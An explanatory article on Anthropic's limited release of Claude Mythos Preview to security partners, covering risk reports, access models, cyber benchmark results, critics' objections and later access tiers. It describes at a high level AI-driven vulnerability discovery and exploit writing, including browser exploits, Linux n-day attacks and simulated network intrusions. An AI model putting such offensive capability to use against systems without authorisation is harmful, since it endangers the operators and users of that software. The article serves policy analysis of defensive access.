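# Releasing a frontier AI model only to critical-infrastructure partners, with a published risk report

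## What is a limited release with a published risk report?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a new large language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access for defensive security work only. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations. The company also published two documents about the model. Its *System Card* (2026) covers the model's tests, abilities and safety problems, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses how likely the model is to contribute to serious harm by acting on its own. Wiblin's podcast episode *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) puts their lengths at 244 and 59 pages.

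In a limited release, also called a gated release, the developer makes a model available only to organisations it has approved, called partners. A general release opens a model to any paying or registered user, usually with safeguards that block some uses. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model is very good at breaking into software, and it wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic.

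### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. The capability that mattered in Mythos Preview was finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (the code or techniques that use them). Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's developers do not know about and so have not fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since patched it. This skill is dual use, meaning that it serves defence and attack equally well, since a criminal could use the model to find the same flaws that defenders use it to find and fix.

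Critical infrastructure usually means power, water, hospitals, communications and other systems whose failure would hurt many people. Anthropic's April announcement was instead about critical *software* infrastructure, meaning code that many other organisations depend on. The two overlap, since a water company runs on other people's software. But utilities mostly joined later, in a second group of partners that Anthropic announced in June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

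A system card describes how the developer tested one model, what the model can do, and what safety problems turned up. In a risk report, the developer argues how much risk its models pose, given their capabilities, their behaviour and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that dates from September 2023, requires the company to publish risk reports. The policy uses "catastrophic" in a strict sense, to mean threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February 2026, introduced risk reports.

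Under version 3.1, the text in force that April, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must set out which catastrophic risks Anthropic considered, its evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, its safeguards and how well they work, the risk that remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Each regular report covers all of the company's public models. If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of what has changed.

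The *Alignment Risk Update* belongs to this second, smaller type, although Anthropic calls it a risk report in its opening line. It covers one model and only misalignment risk, which is harm done by a model acting against its instructions or its developer's intentions. It does not cover misuse risk, which is harm done by people who use a model for bad ends. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of misuse risk, but addressed the model's cyber capabilities in the system card instead.

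The limited release and the risk report were separate policies, and a developer can adopt either without the other. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the RSP. It had also published a report on sabotage risk in February for Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

### From internal use to downloadable weights

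*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the company can access to systems whose every component anyone can download. Four positions on that scale matter here, and the most important difference is who holds the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. While the developer keeps the weights to itself, users can only send requests over a network, and the developer can cut off their access.

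The most closed option is internal use only. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. At this stage the developer can reverse nearly everything by switching the model off, without any customer losing a service, but it cannot take back the news that the model exists. In March a draft blog post about Mythos was accidentally made public. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11% after the story broke.

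In the limited release of Mythos Preview, partners used the model through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without receiving a copy of it. Anthropic could cut off a partner, narrow the permitted uses or end the programme. It could not retrieve what a partner had already got out of the model, such as a list of unpatched flaws or a working exploit. Approved users can also share their passwords or screens with unapproved people. Solaiman points out this weakness but still considers restricted access a useful barrier. OpenAI has also faced this option. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

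A general release with safeguards opens the model to everyone and relies on filters instead of restricting who can use it. Anthropic released a successor model this way on 9 June 2026 and kept a limited release running alongside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor covers two configurations of the same weights. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with new classifiers, which are automated detectors for requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When the cybersecurity classifiers trigger, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. "Limited" and "general" therefore describe how a company offers a model, and a company can offer the same model both ways at once.

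After a general release, the developer can still tighten the classifiers, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with both configurations on 12 June after an order from the US government. But withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it, so a developer might be very reluctant to do it even when it technically can. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

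Once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can no longer withdraw access. Users can copy the file, share it, and retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. A very large model will not run on an ordinary computer, which limits who can use it, but the developer does not control that limit. Developers also do not always choose to make weights downloadable. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to release the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. All the more closed options therefore depend on the developer keeping the weights secure.

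### GPT-2 and structured access

Developers had held models back before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (weights). In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the worry that people might use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It spaced out the releases to study the risks and give other people time to adapt.

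Before releasing the larger models publicly, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to them under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. A centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its output. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums but very little evidence of actual misuse, and they conceded that a state-backed group would be hard to observe.

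Delaying the release also could not stop others from reproducing the model. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 from the published description. One decided not to publish, and another group released a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI concluded that obscurity would no longer work as a strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced that term for a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer sets up the interaction to prevent the user from putting the system to harmful use, or from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. Shevlane starts from the idea that software is both information and a tool. A developer can choose how much of the information to share, but for dual-use technology no amount is right, because a user with enough information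 to run the system can run it for any purpose. Shared information can also spread, and the developer cannot recall it. A developer avoids these problems by letting people use the tool while keeping the information, much as a keycard gives someone access to certain rooms without giving them the whole building.

An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI made available over the internet to approved users in 2020. OpenAI allowed uses it considered generally safe, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could also monitor users and block those who broke the rules. In Shevlane's view, GPT-2 does not qualify, because OpenAI controlled which files it released but had no control over how people then used them. Releasing a smaller model was also a crude safeguard, since a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

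An obvious objection to structured access is that it leaves a company deciding who may use a powerful technology, when the company has a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He adds that releasing a system to everybody spreads power less than it seems to, because each person is free to use the system but has no say over how others use it. The second point is a good one, but the first answers the objection only where somebody outside the company sets the rules.

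### What was new in April 2026

Project Glasswing was a form of structured access, but Anthropic chose the recipients on an unusual basis. OpenAI's partners for GPT-2 were researchers who studied what the model might do to society, and it vetted GPT-3 applicants for whether they were likely to cause harm. Anthropic picked its partners for the systems they defend, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. The public was supposed to benefit indirectly, through repairs to software that people already use.

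OpenAI released its full model after nine months, but Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It aimed to release other Mythos-class models, those with cyber capabilities about equal to Mythos Preview's or greater, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale. The company still ran its usual evaluations, including tests of political bias in ordinary conversation, which matter little when a few dozen organisations use a model for security work. It said it did this to document the model and learn from it while developing the next generation and its safeguards.

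Anthropic had not done this before, but OpenAI had done something similar in August 2019, when it published an early version of its GPT-2 report while still holding back the largest model. Anthropic added an overall verdict on catastrophic risk from a model that outsiders mostly could not examine. It judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models."

### Timeline to December 2026

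- 10 February 2026: Anthropic publishes a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.
- 24 February 2026: Version 3.0 of the RSP takes effect, and Anthropic's staff begin wide internal use of an early Mythos Preview.
- March 2026: A draft blog post reveals the existence of Mythos.
- 2 April 2026: Version 3.1 of the RSP takes effect.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and publishes the system card and the *Alignment Risk Update*.
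- 10 April 2026: Anthropic issues corrections to the *Alignment Risk Update*.
- 2 June 2026: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to partners.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic disables both models for all customers after a US export control directive.
- 30 June 2026: Anthropic announces that the US Department of Commerce has lifted the controls, as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).
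- 1 July 2026: Anthropic restores global access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- 8 July 2026: Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes effect.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic launches a three-tier Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and announces that Glasswing members will move into its Specialized Access tier.

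## Why give a model to infrastructure operators before the public?

Anthropic's case for giving Mythos Preview to partners before the public comes down to four claims:

1. The model finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models.
2. Other developers, including less careful ones, will soon have models that can do the same.
3. Defenders need time to find the flaws, write repairs and get people to install them.
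4. A few organisations maintain code that very many others depend on.

If all four are true, early access for those few organisations protects everybody who runs their code. The benefit depends on defenders getting the capability before attackers do. A general release gives them no head start, because attackers get the model on the same day. Keeping the model inside the company helps defenders very little, because only the company's own staff can use it to look for flaws.

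Most critics dispute the first claim, arguing that cheaper models could already find such flaws. People who expect rivals to need years to catch up doubt the second. The third is weaker if defenders already know about more flaws than they can fix, because finding more would not help much. The fourth is weaker if hackers mostly get in through old software and reused passwords. Other critics say that Anthropic restricted the model for publicity or commercial advantage. Those motives would not contradict any of the four claims, and the restriction could still be sensible.

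In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will fix flaws before they ship the code. They compare it to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. In the short term, the researchers think attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer finds a crash and leaves a human to work out the attack, while Mythos Preview can often find the flaw and work out the attack itself.

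### What the tests showed in April

Anthropic's most striking result concerns exploiting flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crashes that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Mozilla had fixed the underlying flaws in Firefox 148. In each of 250 trials, five per category, the model had to turn a crash into an attack that ran its own code and copied a secret file. Carlini and colleagues count 181 working exploits and 29 more cases of partial control. Opus 4.6 had managed two exploits in several hundred attempts.

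The test was easier than attacking a real user because Anthropic ran only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other defences, such as the sandbox that normally confines a hijacked web page. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed them. In total, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

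The benchmark scores are less informative. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw in open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an updated score of 0.74 for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap nearly in half. Anthropic also ran 35 of the 40 hacking-competition puzzles in Cybench ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. A perfect score cannot show how far a model exceeds the test, and Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative.

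Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects, starting from roughly 7,000 entry points, and graded each run's worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

Outside testers used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking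 puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The model also failed to complete a range that simulates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. According to Epoch AI, the version that partners received has since completed this range in three of ten attempts, so some of the published scores understate what the partners' version could do.

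These results explain a decision made in April, and newer models have since surpassed them. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits.

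### Could cheaper models already find these flaws?

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, is the most widely cited challenge to Anthropic's first claim. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of Aisle, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. He extracted the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download.

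All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider take complete control of a server. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model worked out the whole problem, while another got part of it.

Fort later ran a fairer test that a reader had suggested, giving six models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version. All six found the flaw every time, but only one recognised in all three runs that the repaired code was safe. A tool that keeps reporting problems in sound code is close to useless for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

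Fort says his test does not show small models finding these flaws by themselves in a whole codebase. He argues that the surrounding system, which picks out the code and checks the answers, matters more than the model. Some coverage was less careful. The Decoder wrote in the headline of *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* that small models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs."

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, describes an experiment closer to what Anthropic did. Semgrep, another company that sells code scanning, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models tools and the files containing the two flaws, and told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. The essay also notes that Fort's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw included a hint about where the problem lay. These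 results depend heavily on how much help a model gets.

Fort has better evidence in Aisle's record. Since mid-2025 its system has found 15 publicly catalogued flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and more than 180 across over 30 projects. Fort told readers of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that Aisle matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws and sometimes does better. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) adds that Aisle combines commercial models with open ones trained on its own expertise, and works at a fraction of the cost of brute-force searches with frontier models.

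Specialists with a purpose-built system could find serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed, but that does not mean amateurs could. Anthropic's basic method was to give Mythos Preview a program and a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. For misuse risk, this drop in the skill required may matter more than whether an expert could have found the same flaw.

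Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, had a different reason for doubt. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in his code, and he saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools he already used. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs and does a fairly narrow job. The Firefox team, which works on a much larger program, made 423 security fixes in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos.

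Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already public and matched Mythos Preview on several tests, yet had not set off a wave of attacks. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The security tester's essay reports that on ExploitBench, a harder test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two. However, GPT-5.5 is much cheaper to run and may be the better choice for most security work.

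Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It found no comparable evidence of a leap in finding flaws. The organisations with access reported many more flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic.

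Anthropic's researchers partly agree. Carlini and colleagues say Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they advise defenders without access to start with public models. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named exploit writing as one of the main reasons for the limited release. The first claim is therefore well supported for exploiting flaws, but less so for finding them.

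The leap in exploit writing is a good reason to keep the model away from attackers, but it makes a slightly weaker case for giving defenders a head start, because they mostly need to find, rank and fix flaws. Still, writing an exploit helps with ranking. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as harmless, because a standard defence should have blocked any attack. Only the working exploit showed that the defence did not cover that piece of code. Epoch AI also thinks that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

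### Spread, patching and shared code

The way Mythos Preview got its skills gives some support to the claim that similar models would soon spread. Its ability to exploit software came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and Carlini and colleagues did not train it specifically for that purpose. Every leading developer is pursuing the same improvements. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, a rival on trend would need roughly seven months to catch up. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in about six.

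That head start is short for the work involved. By 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found over the previous weeks. To avoid flooding maintainers, Anthropic checked each flaw before reporting it and sent the most serious cases to human experts. Its disclosure process then allows up to 135 days after each report. A flaw reported in April could therefore remain unpatched until late August or September, and flaws found later could remain unpatched past then.

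A patch also protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. To measure this danger, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One of the more complicated attacks took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. So a programme that produces thousands of patches can create new danger for organisations that update slowly, unless they start installing patches faster.

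Starting with a few maintainers can help many services at once. Nearly every major video service uses FFmpeg, for example, so a repair to it can reach all of them. Anthropic says its partners' systems make up "a very large portion" of the world's shared attack surface (the points where an attacker could get in), but it gives no figure.

Fixing shared code also solves only part of the problem, because repairs by Apple or the Linux Foundation won't change a hospital's passwords. The private cyber ranges that Mythos Preview beat contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, as real networks often do. Axios reports that at least one in five cyber incidents last year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and companies of that size may have few people to deal with these weaknesses.

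### Differential access

The idea of favouring defenders is older than Mythos Preview. By 2025, policy researchers had developed it into a general scheme called differential access. Under this scheme, a developer first assesses how dangerous a model's cyber skills are, and gives more dangerous models to fewer users. It then considers how well each possible user could use and guard the model, and how much the rest of society depends on that user.

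The developer should promote access to weak models. It can open them to everyone and help useful defenders adopt them, for example with subsidies. For more dangerous models, it should give different users different levels of access. A maker of operating systems might get nearly all of a model's capabilities, a small security firm might be able to write a demonstration exploit but not plan a whole attack, and everyone else would get a filtered version.

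"Deny by default" is for the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, or one that exploits flaws faster than the usual process can report and repair them. Only a few carefully vetted defenders get access, but the developer is still supposed to look for defenders who could benefit. If it shuts everyone out and attackers steal the model or build their own, defenders will face it with no experience of anything similar.

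Restricting access also shuts out some defenders, including independent researchers and small security companies, which find many flaws. Water utilities and schools are attractive targets with little money for security, and they are unlikely to pass a strict test of whether they can keep a dangerous model secure. To help protect such organisations, the scheme favours suppliers whose work protects others downstream. Project Glasswing took this approach in April and most resembles deny by default. The three-tier programme that Anthropic introduced in October is closer to managed access.

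### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose attackers with a model like Mythos Preview could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Early access lets partners find 60% of these flaws, which they would otherwise have missed, and they patch half of those before rivals catch up. That closes 300 flaws (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5) and leaves 700 open.

Access might also leak to attackers. Assume the worst case, in which the leak happens at the start and wipes out the whole benefit. Assume it also does as much extra harm as leaving another 1,000 flaws open, because attackers get the model months early. If the chance of a leak is q, the expected benefit is (1 − q) × 300 and the expected harm is q × 1,000. Early access is then better than locking the model away if q is below 300/1,300, or about 23%.

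| Illustrative case | Extra share found | Share patched in time | Flaws closed | Leak chance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 50% | 300 | 23% |
| Long head start, fast patching | 80% | 90% | 720 | 42% |
| Slow patching | 60% | 5% | 30 | 3% |
| Public models find most of the same flaws | 10% | 50% | 50 | 5% |

Early access helps most when rivals are far behind, partners patch quickly and the model finds flaws that other tools miss. It helps little if any one of these conditions is badly lacking. In the slow-patching case, partners would close only 50 flaws even if the model found every one, but they would close 300 by patching half of those they already find. Money for maintainers could do more good than a better model in that case. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million in credits for using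 the model.

The last row shows why the disagreement with Fort matters. If public models would have found most of the same flaws anyway, the developer is risking a leak for a small gain.

The calculation leaves a lot out. It treats all flaws as equal, although one in the Linux kernel may matter more than hundreds elsewhere. An attacker may also need only one way in, so closing 300 flaws out of 1,000 could do less than 30% of the good of closing them all. And it compares early access only with locking the model away, not with general release. An unfiltered general release would give attackers the model immediately, as if a leak were certain, but would also give it to every defender.

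### Other explanations for the restriction

Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, made a similar charge. According to the security tester's essay, Schneier relied mainly on research by Aisle, a company he advises. Aisle sells a competing approach, so its claims need careful checking, as do Anthropic's claims about its own product. Withholding a model because it is too powerful is good advertising, but the AI Security Institute, which has no such product to sell, also found a substantial improvement in its tests.

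Anthropic says the restriction cost it money. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June to make one generally available. According to Constantin, Amodei was replying to a critic and listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. He had good reason to emphasize the loss, and his statement doesn't show how much the publicity was worth in return. Still, it is hard to see why a company would give up months of sales of its best model just for attention.

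A shortage of computing capacity could also make a company ration a large model. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Scarcity would explain why there were few users, but not why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. A company that only lacked chips could have raised the price or started a waiting list, and let customers use the model for whatever was most profitable.

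Anthropic may also have wanted to protect the model from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Fewer users means fewer chances to do this. Anthropic does worry about distillation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 also passes certain distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. But the partners in April included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI models themselves. Contracts may well forbid them to copy Mythos Preview, and a few large companies are easier to monitor than millions of anonymous users. Even so, copying was probably not Anthropic's main concern, since it gave competitors access first.

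Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous. It says the company's behaviour is understandable in economic terms and that Anthropic differs from others in how it justifies that behaviour. Part of the answer is that Fable 5 came with new safeguards, which Anthropic had made its condition for a general release. By then, a release was compatible with both safety and profit, so the June release reveals little about which mattered more. The choice of partners in April is better evidence, and it fits the head-start argument more closely than it fits any of the commercial explanations.

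## Who gets access, and who chooses them?

In April Anthropic picked its partners privately, and the ones it named were mostly large technology companies. By October it had replaced the list with a programme that any security team can apply to, and the US government was helping it review applicants for the highest level of access.

### The first 50 partners

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all of them American. Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems, and Amazon Web Services rents out computing power. NVIDIA and Broadcom make chips, Cisco makes network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. JPMorganChase is a bank, and the Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that supports open-source projects.

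Anthropic's announcement did not name the other 40 or so organisations. It described them only as building or maintaining critical software infrastructure, and did not explain how Anthropic had chosen among the many that fit that description. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. Others had to ask, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic.

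Divided evenly among the first 50 organisations, Anthropic's usage credits of up to $100 million would have come to at most $2 million each. Once the credits ran out, the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $375. A bank could easily afford that, but a volunteer project that wanted to scan its code repeatedly would need credits.

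### The June expansion

Anthropic wanted to add partners sooner than it did. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes an earlier plan to bring the total to roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government objected because Anthropic lacked computing power, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

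On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, based in more than 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code that many other organisations rely on. Every new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

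Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it made the estimate. A test like this favours large organisations and suppliers. A water company serving a city of 200,000 people would fail it, even if an attack could cut off the whole city's water, while a company that makes pump controllers for thousands of water companies might pass. This makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a few approvals, but it means that critical-infrastructure partners are rarely local utilities.

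Outsiders cannot easily check the choices because Anthropic did not name the new partners. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports, citing its own sources, that they included Netskope and Rubrik, which specialise in cloud security and data management. Secrecy is defensible because attackers could use a public list to decide whose accounts to steal, but it also hides any favouritism.

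Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, its roughly 200 partners made up no more than about 0.1% of them.

### From a closed list to three tiers

In August Anthropic began to widen access without giving more people the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can instruct the model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. The risk is much lower when users can receive only a suggested patch or a security alert. Anthropic therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, and began working with security companies to build the model into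 their products. A hospital could then benefit through a supplier without needing Anthropic's approval.

The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with its separate Cyber Verification Program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the latter had given vetted security teams fewer restrictions on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic assigns applicants to a tier mainly by the kind of work they do, and the higher tiers permit more dangerous work.

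The middle tier is for red teams, which look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Penetration testing is a similar exercise in which testers try to break in. The table gives the admission rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Penetration testing firms and in-house or government red teams | Teams authorised to attack critical systems, such as power grids, as a test |
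| Individuals? | Yes | No | No |
| Main evidence | Verified identity and a description of the security work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

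Defense Access is fairly easy to get. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the authentication must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer accepted. Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that infrastructure operators of any size can apply, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities.

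Red Team Access requires much more paperwork. A company with its own red team must document its security programme, for instance with a recognised security certificate or at least a year of running a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It must give the team's name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test. It must also show that the team is competent through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Infrastructure operators can cite a security obligation that applies to their sector as evidence of a security programme, but they must also provide their listing in the sector's registry.

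An outside testing firm needs only one of several credentials, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it is at least a year old, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. This second route makes access fairer, because otherwise only established firms could get in. Both kinds of applicant must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

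Anthropic states that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and it steers most operators towards Defense Access. Its examples of work suited to Specialized Access are authorised attacks on flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that move money between banks. An applicant must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access and meet further security requirements, including single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic vets each member of the Specialized Access tier together with the US government.

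Organisations already in Project Glasswing move into the top tier without new approval for current models. A grid operator that applies today has to prove that it needs Specialized Access, while a software company that Anthropic picked in April does not. Anthropic has had six months to get to know its partners, so it has some reason to trust them, but the choices it made privately in the spring still determine who has the fewest restrictions.

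An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page lists reasons why an organisation might be refused. These include work that is not defensive and an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm. Anthropic also considers the law where the organisation operates, the chance that somebody diverts the model to other uses, and the chance that an authority forces the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions are sensible, because an organisation that must obey its government's demands for access cannot really promise to use a model only for defence. But they could exclude an honest hospital or utility because of the country it is in.

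An applicant that Anthropic turns down can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI and Google

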